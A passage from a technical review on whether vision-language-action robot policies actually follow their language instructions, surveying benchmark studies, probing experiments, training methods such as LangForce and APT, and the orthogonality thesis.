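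Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by slight shifts in starting positions. The instruction, objects, background and rule for success stay the same. Each task in the Object suite also has its own scene, so a policy can select the right object by recognising the scene alone.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the extent of this by removing the instructions. They tested three models trained on LIBERO demonstrations: π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces movements faster.

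| Suite | π0.5 with instructions | π0.5 without | OpenVLA-OFT without | π0 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 68.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| Long | 92.4% | 71.6% | 85.0% | 15.6% |

The Goal scores are close to the best a policy could do without instructions. If a scene is used for K equally common tasks, such a policy can do no better than pick one of them, so its success rate is at most about 1/K. In the Object suite, K is 1 and the limit is 100%, which OpenVLA-OFT nearly reaches. In the Goal suite, K is 10 and the limit is 10%, and π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both score about that.

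π0 did much worse than the other two without instructions. It may depend more on the words, or an empty instruction may simply disrupt its movements, since it probably never trained on one.

The original LIBERO study contained an early hint of this problem. Liu and colleagues gave their policies either a description of each task or just its ID, and the descriptions worked no better. The policies were small and had no VLM, but the result makes sense if a sentence serves only as a label for one of a fixed set of behaviours.

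### Nonsense, blank and reworded instructions

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The robot made nearly the same movements as before. They also kept the original instruction and put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, and the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air.

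A nonsense instruction has no correct response, and a person who received one in a familiar kitchen might also do the usual job. The cases with the soup and the missing bottle are more worrying because they suggest that the policies had memorised where to reach and weren't checking what was there. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when the team moved the target objects by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4.

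The team also tried a simple new combination of skills. The robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite the instructions. In one example, a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove became an "area designated for cooking heat adjustment". The paper tested ten policies on these rewrites and on six other kinds of change, such as a different camera position. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second smallest effect of the seven.

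Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies largely ignore language. This is convincing for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success on the Object suite hardly changed when they deleted the instruction. But π0's success fell from 94.2% to 61.0% with reworded instructions, which would not have happened if it ignored the words. The two studies also disagree about where OpenVLA-OFT needs instructions. Without them, Fei and colleagues report a large drop only on the Long suite, whereas Fang and colleagues found 85.0% success on Long and 10.0% on Goal. Fang and colleagues' result fits the design of the suites much better.

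A policy could score high on reworded instructions because it understands many phrasings or because it ignores the instructions. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded in 91.2% of the reworded LIBERO-Plus tasks, and one in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 83.9%. *RoboSeed* warns that its score doesn't show that the policy understands all variations in language.

### Asking for something else

The ambiguity disappears when the new instruction requires a different action from the original. Fei and colleagues tested this by asking for another object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot fetched the object it had fetched in training.

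LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, extends this idea to 50 tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. In some, the instruction names an object that had only been part of the background. Others have several steps or involve objects missing from the LIBERO training data. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot finished the task, and they recorded the same for the task the robot had learned in that scene.

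| Policy | Touched the named object | Finished the new task | Touched the usual object | Finished the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

Completion rates on the new tasks were low partly because of poor dexterity, since the robot had little or no practice with some of the objects. But poor dexterity doesn't explain why, in 60.9% of trials, π0.5 completed a task that nobody had asked for.

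Fang and colleagues then removed the usual object from some of the scenes and repeated the new instructions. π0.5 touched the named object in 68.5% of trials, up from 39.3%, and its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policy and the sentence were the same in both conditions, so much of the failure came from the presence of the usual object. A less crowded table might be easier anyway, so removing an unrelated object would be a useful comparison.

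### Ketchup, milk and four policies

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the simplest version of the test on a wider range of policies. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object contains six objects that the robot can see and reach. They replaced the original target's name in the instruction with the name of each of the other five objects, so "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became, for example, "pick up the milk and place it in the basket".

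This is about as easy as a new instruction can be, because the verb and the basket stay the same and every object is in the training set. The researchers recorded which object the robot clearly went for and whether it completed the task with that object. They repeated the test with two of the policies in six real scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it | Went for the newly named object | Completed the task with it |
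|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5% | 69.5% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 90.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8% | 74.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 90.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Choosing among the six objects at random would pick the named one about 17% of the time, so all four policies did worse than chance. The new word did have some effect on π0.5, which went for the newly named object in 13.0% of trials. With the original instructions it can rarely have gone for another object, because it succeeded in 98.2% of trials. The world-action models did no better than the VLAs, so learning to predict video doesn't by itself make a policy follow instructions.

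In simulation, when π0.5 went for the newly named object, it completed the task about 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the original object, so physical skill was not the main obstacle there. On the real robot, it completed the task roughly 54% of the time with new objects and 92% with original ones, but those figures rest on very few attempts. The published percentages are consistent with 120 trials per policy, which would mean that π0.5 went for the new object 13 times and completed the task in 7 of them.

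### Ten tasks in one scene

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that these policies do not ignore language entirely. They replaced whole instructions with random sentences built from templates and word lists, which can produce instructions such as "Find the rusty trophy and bring it to the volcano". They then checked how often each policy still completed the original task.

| Policy | Object: original instruction | Object: random sentence | Goal: original instruction | Goal: random sentence |
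|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 64.9% | 98.0% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 52.8% | 97.5% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 87.0% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 49.2% | 97.2% | 12.0% |

In the Object suite, the policies often did the usual task despite the nonsense instructions. In the Goal suite they almost never did, and the rates are close to the 10% expected from picking one of ten tasks at random.

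The ordinary Goal score is a kind of instruction-swap test, because all ten tasks use the same scene. π0.5 completed the right task 98.0% of the time when given the correct instruction. So the kind of policy that fetched the ketchup when asked for the milk can use instructions to choose among ten behaviours. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, confirmed this with a modified π0.5 trained on the Goal suite. When they gave it the instruction for a different task, its success rate on the original task fell from 75.59% to 2.88%.

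The difference is that a policy can infer the task from the scene alone only when each scene has one task. When ten tasks share a scene, the policy has to use the instruction. The Goal results are limited, though, because all ten tasks and their sentences were in the training data, and choosing among memorised instructions is much easier than following a new one.

The team also replaced only the nouns, and π0.5 performed surprisingly well, with 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal. This test is weaker than it looks because the software replaced only words on a list of 45 common objects, which includes "plate" and "basket" but not "stove", "milk" or "ketchup". An instruction like "Push the tiger to the front of the stove" therefore still identifies the task.

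### Evidence from inside the network

When a robot asked for milk picks up ketchup, the word "milk" may have been lost somewhere inside the network, or it may have survived without affecting the choice of object. Jiang and colleagues looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact off a network's internal values. They averaged the values at the instruction's words into one list of numbers x for each combination of scene and instruction. The probe gives each possible object c a score, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, and picks the highest:

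$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; (x^{\top} W + b)_{c}$$

The researchers fit the probe's weights W and offsets b on some of the examples and tested it on others, without changing the policy. For both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probe identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly, even though the robots mostly went for a different one.

The probe's success shows that the information was still present at the points where the team looked. It doesn't show that the part of the network that produces movements used that information, or that the network had connected the word to the right object in the picture. The probe was also likely to succeed. The team took the values from the instruction's own words, and every sentence followed the same template, so the values for "milk" and "ketchup" would differ simply because the words do.

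Another test comes closer to the movements. At each layer of the network, and at each step in turning noise into a movement, the team used the policy's own output stage to convert the unfinished internal values into a movement. Then they compared the result under a changed instruction q with the result under the original one:

$$D_q = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \hat{a}_q - \hat{a}_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

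Here â is the predicted movement and d is how many numbers it contains. Random sentences changed the prediction most, naming another object in the scene changed it less, and naming an absent object changed it least. The words therefore reach the part of the network that produces movements. But D measures only the size of a change, so a shift towards the milk would count the same as an equally large shift in a useless direction. The comparison also used just one recorded episode per policy.

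The researchers then examined attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the network's next computation. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the word for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. They also estimated that the instruction supplied about 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot, and under 2% on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks.

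These shares are a poor guide to how much the words matter. On RoboTwin, replacing the instruction with random sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%, even though the instruction's share was below 2%. On LIBERO, the share hardly varied, although the policy depended on its instruction far more in the Goal suite than in the Object suite. Jiang and colleagues note that none of this establishes a cause.

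To show that a policy's internal values affect what the robot does, researchers have to change those values and see whether the robot behaves differently. Yin and Zhang did this for a related problem with VLA-Adapter, a small VLA that often fails when someone rewords a Goal instruction. During a reworded trial, they replaced the language model's output just before the last block of the movement network with the output for the original wording. Success rose from 60% to 96%, which shows that the policy acts on those values and that rewording had distorted them. Because the replacement supplied the right task, the experiment leaves open whether the reworded values still contained it.

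Their next experiment is better evidence for that. They used eight of the tasks to find 32 directions in which rewording typically shifts the internal values, then removed those directions from the values for the other two tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 episodes. Removing directions can't add knowledge of the task, so it must have been there already. A similar experiment with the ketchup and the milk would show whether "milk" is present in a form that the rest of the network could use.

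### When a word selects a place

A policy that depends on its instructions may still have learned the wrong meaning for them. If the apple is always on the left of the table in training, a policy can learn to reach left when told to "grasp the apple". It would need the instruction to succeed in those scenes, but it wouldn't need to identify the apple.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested this in simulation with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. The table had five regions. Each object appeared in three of them during training and in the other two during the test. The training data for the policy, a small VLA called SmolVLA, therefore covered every object and every region, but not the pairings used in the test.

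| Pairing of object and region | Grasped the named object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With 100 trials in each row, chance can't explain these differences. The arm presumably went to one of the places where the named object used to be and sometimes grasped whatever was there now. All five objects were equally likely targets, so the test didn't go against any habit tied to the scene as a whole. The policy hadn't learned to separate an object's identity from its location.

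A robot asked for the milk in the ketchup scene may also have to reach for it in a place where it has never picked up the milk. Some of the failures in LIBERO-Object may therefore come from memorised locations as well as from a tendency to reach for the usual target. Memorised locations would also help to explain how a policy can score 98% on the Goal suite, where each object has a fixed place, and still do badly when objects are moved. On that suite, Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time with changed positions, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

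Emukpere and colleagues also trained policies on increasingly varied object positions. When each object stayed within a region of 4 by 6 cm, similar to LIBERO's, SmolVLA grasped the right object in 90% of trials. When objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA did so in 2% of trials and π0.5 in 6%. Training SmolVLA on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 made no difference.

They interpret this as reliable grasping but unreliable choice of target. The results for held-out pairings support that reading fairly well, but those for random positions don't. SmolVLA grasped any object in only 12% of the random-position trials, and even with a single object on the table, and so no target to choose, it succeeded in only 15%. It seems to have had trouble finding and grasping objects in general. The π0.5 result is also hard to interpret, because the team trained only its action expert and left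 the VLM unchanged.

### The reply about narrow training

The main objection to all these experiments is that they test policies after fine-tuning on narrow data. π0.5 was originally trained on broad data, but the version in the LIBERO tests was then fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, often with one task per scene. A failure in those tests may reflect the fine-tuning more than the general model.

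Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5's internal activations before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object produced similar activations regardless of the scene. Afterward, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. A probe could still recover the object's name from them, but the name accounted for less of the variation.

Fang and colleagues found that just two demonstrations of each alternative task greatly improved a robot's success on those tasks. They fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each scene and varied the number of demonstrations of the alternatives. With none, the robot completed 3 of 40 trials across four alternative tasks. One demonstration of each raised this to 8, and two raised it to 22. The extra demonstrations may have taught the robot to use its instructions, or may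 just have taught it four more tasks. Only tests on further tasks without demonstrations could distinguish these explanations.

In another scene from the same paper, the robot had practised with a cup and was then asked for a cube or a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. It succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the cube and 6 of 10 with the basketball. These results are much better than those on LIBERO and suggest that some of what the robot learned in broad training survives fine-tuning. But four of the five failures with the cube came from the habit it had learned with the cup.

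Narrow fine-tuning explains much of this failure to follow new instructions, but not all of it, since the broadly trained π0.5 also did poorly on the reversed bin and fridge tasks. The failure also matters in practice because companies normally deploy these models by fine-tuning them on a modest set of demonstrations. A robot that has packed ketchup for a month may well keep packing it when someone asks for milk.

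### Testing a broadly trained policy

LIBERO scores can't settle the question for broadly trained policies, because a policy has to train on LIBERO to score well. A fair test would use the general model without any training in the test scenes, and would need a way to find out what the model usually does there. If the training data is private, outsiders can't count how often each task appears, but they can give the robot an empty or vague instruction many times and record which object it goes for.

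The researchers would then ask the robot for something else it is known to be able to do. To check that ability, they could make the same request with the usual object removed, as Fang and colleagues did. If the robot fetches the milk 90% of the time when there is no ketchup and 40% of the time when there is, the difference measures the strength of the habit. They should also swap the two objects' positions in half of the trials, so that a policy can't succeed by associating a word with a location.

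Tests should score the robot's choice of object separately, and they should change the verb in the instruction as well as the object. Most of the tests in this section change which object the robot should handle, so they provide little evidence about whether it would push the milk when told to, instead of picking it up.

Such a test needs many trials if the effect is small. Jiang and colleagues found gaps so large that a few dozen trials would have been enough. But a better policy might choose correctly 90% of the time without a conflict and 80% of the time with one, and reliably telling those rates apart takes about 200 trials in each condition.

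## LangForce and APT: training a policy to use the instruction

A robot that fetches ketchup when asked for milk may still have a perfect score on the measure used to train it.

Suppose a dataset contains two scenes, equally often. In one, ketchup and milk stand next to a basket, and every recording shows the ketchup going into the basket. In the other, a bowl stands next to a stove, and every recording shows the bowl going onto the stove. For any scene o, the movements in the data are a mixture over the instructions that appear there:

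$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_{l} p(l \mid o)\; p(a \mid o, l)$$

Each scene has only one instruction, so the instruction has a probability of 1 and the sum has a single term. On this data, p(a | o, l) = p(a | o). A policy that ignores l can therefore score as well under the imitation formula as one that uses it.

Now suppose that half of the recordings in the ketchup scene show the milk going into the basket, with a matching instruction. For simplicity, this example treats each task as a single movement. A policy that uses the words can still give the right movement a probability of 1, and log 1 = 0. Without the words, it can do no better than give each movement a probability of 0.5, and log 0.5 = −0.69. The loss in the stove scene is still 0, so the average loss without the words is 0.35 over both scenes.

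| Recordings in the ketchup scene | Best score with the words | Best score without them | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ketchup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half ketchup, half milk | 0 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 99% ketchup, 1% milk | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

A few unusual recordings therefore do very little to train a policy to use the instruction. The stove scene still does nothing to train this, so the policy will follow a new instruction there only if what it learned from the ketchup and milk examples carries over.

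Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, prove a general version of this:

$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, l) = I(a; l \mid o) \le H(l \mid o)$$

The left side is the penalty for ignoring the instruction. H(l | o) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. To estimate it, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one random frame of a recording. For LIBERO data with ten instructions, the uncertainty was 0.0000000016, effectively zero. For their own pick-and-place dataset, with 75 instructions and four objects in each scene, it was 0.072, which is under 2% of what it would be if the image revealed nothing about the instruction. One likely reason is that many frames show the gripper already moving toward an object, so the instruction is needed only at the start.

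The proof shows that a policy can ignore the words with almost no increase in training loss, but it doesn't show that a network will do so. Xu and colleagues argue that training favours the scene-only policy because it is simpler. That is plausible, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

### Training without any instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by training a VLA with every instruction hidden. Most of the earlier tests instead gave a blank instruction to a policy trained with instructions.

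On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with them. With 50 trials per task, a gap this small could be due to chance. On the six tasks that involve closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave, the policy without instructions succeeded slightly more often (54.0% against 50.3%).

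The version without instructions also did well on three of the LIBERO suites, succeeding in 99.6% of trials on Object, 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long. On Goal, where the scene leaves the task ambiguous, it succeeded in 9.8% of trials, just under the 10% limit for such a policy. The version with instructions succeeded in 97.4%.

The third pilot used more varied recordings, from Bridge and RT-1. The training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help to predict movements in this data, although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable. In the SimplerEnv simulator, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, even though the scenes contain little besides an object and its destination. It seems to have learned to link how a place looked with what people did there, which didn't help in a simulator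 that looked different.

### LangForce's log-likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule splits a language-conditioned policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid o, l) = p(a \mid o)\;\frac{p(l \mid a, o)}{p(l \mid o)}$$

The scene-only prior p(a | o) describes which movements are common in this scene. The likelihood p(l | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits a given movement. If the scene already determines the instruction, the fraction equals 1 and only the prior is left.

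LangForce adds a term to training that rewards a large log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of that fraction:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(l \mid a, o) - \log p(l \mid o)$$

In the scene where reaching for the milk has a 1% probability without the instruction, reaching for it when asked scores log(1/0.01) = 4.6, while reaching for the ketchup when asked scores only 0.01. The log ratio is highest when the instruction calls for an action that is unlikely given the scene alone. In the stove scene, the log ratio is always log 1 = 0.

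Averaged over the data, the ratio equals the increase in loss from ignoring the instruction, so it also can't exceed H(l | o). If every scene has only one task, H(l | o) is zero and LangForce can't help. It can only help a network make better use of the ambiguity in the data, including scenes that look alike but have different tasks.

The implementation relies on the order of the VLM's inputs, because each input can use information only from those before it. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned placeholders, called action queries, and pass only their values to the part of the network that generates movements. The movements can depend on the instruction if the queries come after it, but only on the image if the queries come before it, which gives the scene-only prior. For the extra term, the VLM predicts the instruction from the image and the queries placed before the instruction, and training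 compares this prediction with one made from the image alone.

This follows the derivation only loosely, because the movement a in the formula can add information about the instruction that the image lacks, while queries that draw only on the image can't. The experiments also suggest that the ratio accounts for only part of the improvement. In SimplerEnv, the ordinary VLA succeeded in 55.2% of trials, adding the queries raised this to 57.5%, training both arrangements without the ratio gave 61.3%, and the full method reached 66.5%. Those scenes rarely require a choice between objects, so the gain is weak evidence of better instruction following.

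A more relevant test used real vegetables. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, then asked a Franka arm for one of them. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary VLA in 71. All four tasks were familiar, so the test measures how well a policy chooses among known tasks, and some of the gain may come from better grasping. With a red block, a colour absent from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, the ordinary VLA in 2 and π0.5 in 7, so LangForce showed no clear advantage over π0.5.

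Fang and colleagues use a similar contrast while the robot is running. Their Counterfactual Action Guidance combines the actions from a VLA with those from a policy that is given only the scene, to strengthen the effect of the instruction. The original VLA stays unchanged, but the robot has to run a second policy. They report consistent improvements on LIBERO-CF and on real robots.

### APT: movements first, words second

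*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factorisation to decide the order of training. When robot training begins, the VLM has usually been trained on billions of words and pictures, while the action expert starts with random weights. The researchers argue that the untrained action expert quickly learns the scene shortcut and that its early errors also damage the VLM.

APT therefore starts by deliberately training the scene-only policy from the derivation. The VLM stays fixed, a mask hides the instruction, and the action expert learns which movements tend to follow from an image. In the second stage, APT adds ten new layers between the existing ten, makes the instruction visible, and trains the whole network. Since the action expert has already learned most of what it can predict from the image, further improvement has to come largely from the instruction.

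A gate controls how much of the VLM's information enters each layer:

$$h^{\text{in}}_{i+1} = h^{\text{out}}_{i} + \sigma(w_i)\,\phi_i(o, l)$$

Here h is the action expert's internal values, φ is the VLM's values at a similar depth, and σ turns the learned number w into a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight near 0, a layer relies mainly on the action expert's own values. The gate lets training add language gradually, without overwriting what the action expert has learned about movement. BayesVLA, a 2025 method from the same group, goes further by freezing the scene-only part before adding language.

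The team tested APT on LIBERO-PRO, where one kind of test changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and another swaps the objects' positions but keeps the instruction.

| Policy | New instruction: Spatial | New instruction: Object | New instruction: Goal | New instruction: Long | Moved objects: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 48% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 7% |
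| APT | 62% | 17% | 20% | 12% | 27% |

Both methods clearly help with swapped instructions, but the results are still poor outside the Spatial suite. APT's 17% on Object is no better than a policy would score by choosing objects at random and grasping them perfectly. LangForce did worse than π0.5 when objects moved. Xu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, suspect that LangForce relies too heavily on the instruction and too little on the image.

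Their best-controlled evidence comes from simulated pick-and-place, where they trained the same network with and without the language-free stage. That stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. The comparison with π0.5 is less reliable, because how carefully a team sets up a competing model can affect the results as much as the method does. On what appears to be the same test with unfamiliar objects, π0.5 scored 38% in the BayesVLA paper and 70% in the APT paper. The higher score exceeds BayesVLA's own 56%.

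On a real robot arm, after 30 demonstrations per task, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with unfamiliar objects, and π0.5 succeeded in 36. The researchers also tested a new combination of tasks, in which the robot had to store items in a box, close it, and then put something on a plate. Both policies succeeded when a person gave the two instructions one after the other. When a single prompt contained both, APT still did well, but π0.5 almost always failed, typically by trying to put everything in the box. All the objects were familiar, so the difficulty was in following a longer instruction.

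### Adding other instructions to the same scene

The derivation suggests that giving each scene more than one task would be a more direct remedy. Lian and colleagues call this the fundamental long-term solution, but collecting new demonstrations is expensive. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates the missing examples from existing recordings.

A VLM takes a frame where the robot could have done something else and proposes an instruction for that alternative. If a recording shows corn going into a pot and a plate is also in view, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". The VLM or a small helper model then converts this into a simple command such as "move the corn to the plate", and a separate policy, trained on real recordings, produces the movement. The same image now appears with two instructions and two movements, which raises H(l | o).

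Eleven people checked a sample from the navigation data and judged about 70% of the invented instructions correct. Some of the invented movements would have caused collisions. Even so, adding these examples raised a wheeled robot's success rate on 27 navigation tasks by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. On a WidowX arm, the two policies did about equally well when the scene contained only the relevant objects, but the CAST policy succeeded twice as often when distracting objects were present. This is strong evidence that the method improved the use of language, since better grasping would have helped in both cases.

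### Keeping what the VLM already knows

A policy can attend to every word of an instruction and still fail because robot training has damaged its understanding of those words. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with VLM2VLA, which writes movements as ordinary text. RT-2 also produced text, but its bin numbers had no meaning to the original VLM. VLM2VLA names a step, describes the motion ("move down and slightly forward"), and then writes the distances as numbers. This text resembles what the VLM already knows, so the team can train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged.

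They compared it with OpenVLA and with a version that replaced the digits with rarely used tokens.

| Instruction | OpenVLA | VLM2VLA with special tokens | VLM2VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the carrot | 78% | 57% | 62% |
| The same in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi | 1% | 28% | 53% |
| Pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character | 0% | 30% | 60% |

The version with special tokens answered image questions about as well as the full version but did only half as well on the last two tests. The policy must therefore connect the VLM's knowledge to movement as well as retain it. LangForce reports a similar result for an ordinary VLA trained to predict instructions from images. The model stayed fluent, but its success rate rose by less than two points.

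*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) takes a policy that has already lost these abilities and blends its parameters with those of the original VLM, which takes little compute. For π0.5, this raised accuracy on a standard picture-question test from 8% to 49%. Success on familiar LIBERO tasks hardly changed, so the robot evidently doesn't need most of its general knowledge for them.

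*InstructVLA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) preserves the VLM in a similar way but also teaches it to apply its knowledge. After learning to move, the model trains on rewritten commands, questions about scenes, and indirect requests. The researchers then tested it on 80 new simulated tasks, including "I want to clean the table. Pick a suitable tool for me." Its success rate was 96% higher than that of a fine-tuned OpenVLA, or nearly double, and 29% higher than that of a policy for which GPT-4o interpreted the instructions. A separate planner, as in SayCan, is therefore not always better, even when the planner is a much larger model.

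### Costs, and the lack of new movements

| Method | Where the developers tested it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Three simulated benchmarks, a Franka arm | Slightly longer training; no extra delay on the robot |
| APT | LIBERO variants and pick-and-place in simulation, a Piper arm | An additional training stage of 100,000 steps |
| CAST | A wheeled robot, a WidowX arm | A second policy and, for the arm, 500,000 examples generated with Gemini |
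| InstructVLA | Simulation, real robots | 650,000 examples annotated by GPT-4o, plus continued training on web data |
| VLM2VLA | A WidowX arm | About 6 seconds per round of movement, no wrist rotation, and a separate model to check each step |

These methods mostly help a robot choose among movements it can already make. Most of the tests involve picking things up and putting them down, and CAST's invented examples can contain only movements that its helper policy learned from real recordings.

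The test that comes closest to requiring a new movement is one of BayesVLA in simulation. Xu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 recordings each of opening an oven and opening a drawer, then had it open a microwave, whose door turns about a different axis. It succeeded in 38% of trials, while no other model tested exceeded 10%. After ten demonstrations it reached 74%. But BayesVLA also uses a ready-made model that proposes where to grip an object, and the researchers credit this with finding the unfamiliar handle. Performance on the microwave fell sharply without that part. The result probably came more from better grasping than from better use of the instruction, which is consistent with π0.7's dependence on varied robot data for its new short tasks.

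## Whether an instruction counts as a goal

Even if methods like LangForce and APT worked perfectly, and a robot did any feasible thing that anyone asked, it would still be unclear whether each instruction gave the robot a new goal or only a new input. The difference matters because the orthogonality thesis is about goals.

### The thesis and its limits

Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. For example, a machine could be excellent at all three and have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

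Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal could still be very hard in practice.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that merely checking them would cripple the agent. His restricted claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

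### Replacing the objective

Armstrong's simplest argument starts from the textbook picture of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the best expected result:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{x} P(x \mid s, a)\; U(x)$$

Here P is the probability of outcome x if the agent takes action a in situation s, and the utility function U measures how much the agent values that outcome. P contains everything the agent knows about the world. If a programmer replaces U, the agent uses the same knowledge to pursue a different goal, so the thesis is trivially true for agents built this way.

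SayCan comes close to this design. It multiplies a skill's usefulness by its chance of success, which is what the formula gives if a skill can only succeed or fail and failure is worth nothing. A new instruction changes the usefulness scores but not the estimates of success. The match is loose because SayCan's usefulness score is the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text.

Neural networks usually have no separate utility function to replace, as Armstrong acknowledges, so the argument needs other support. One example is an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a less capable agent with a goal G. That agent would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and pick the one that served G best, and the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore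 believe that nobody could build such an oracle.

### From instructions to goals

Bostrom and Armstrong wrote about hypothetical agents, so applying their thesis to a learned robot policy is an inference. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) discusses the thesis alongside an imagined domestic robot that might serve the family cat for dinner, but that is a warning about badly chosen goals and involves no trained policy. An argument from real robots would go roughly like this:

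1. One set of weights (the network's parameters) controls the robot.
2. With different instructions, those weights produce different tasks.
3. The robot is about equally competent at these tasks.
4. Therefore, the robot's competence does not depend on a fixed goal.

The claim about a single set of weights is fairly safe, although some of π0.7's best results needed a second network to generate subgoal images. Instructions often change the task, but this can fail even in easy cases, as when robots asked for milk fetched ketchup.

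Equal competence across instructions is harder to establish because tasks differ in difficulty. A robot that unscrews a light bulb more reliably than it screws one in may just be doing an easier job. A fair comparison needs two purposes that require the same movements, and π0.7's developers published no scores for the ordinary versions of their reversed tasks. Competence does seem to vary with the instruction, based on the available figures. π0.7 did worse on unseen tasks than on many familiar ones, and π0 finished fewer INT-ACT tasks when only the wording changed.

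*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a procedure from Everitt and colleagues that would suit robots. Researchers first measure what a system can do in controlled conditions and work out the best it could achieve with those abilities. They then observe how readily it uses them for a given task. Checking that a robot can fetch the milk when there is no ketchup is a simple version of the first stage.

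Even with equal competence, the conclusion needs another premise: that the instruction is the robot's goal.

### Orders and final goals

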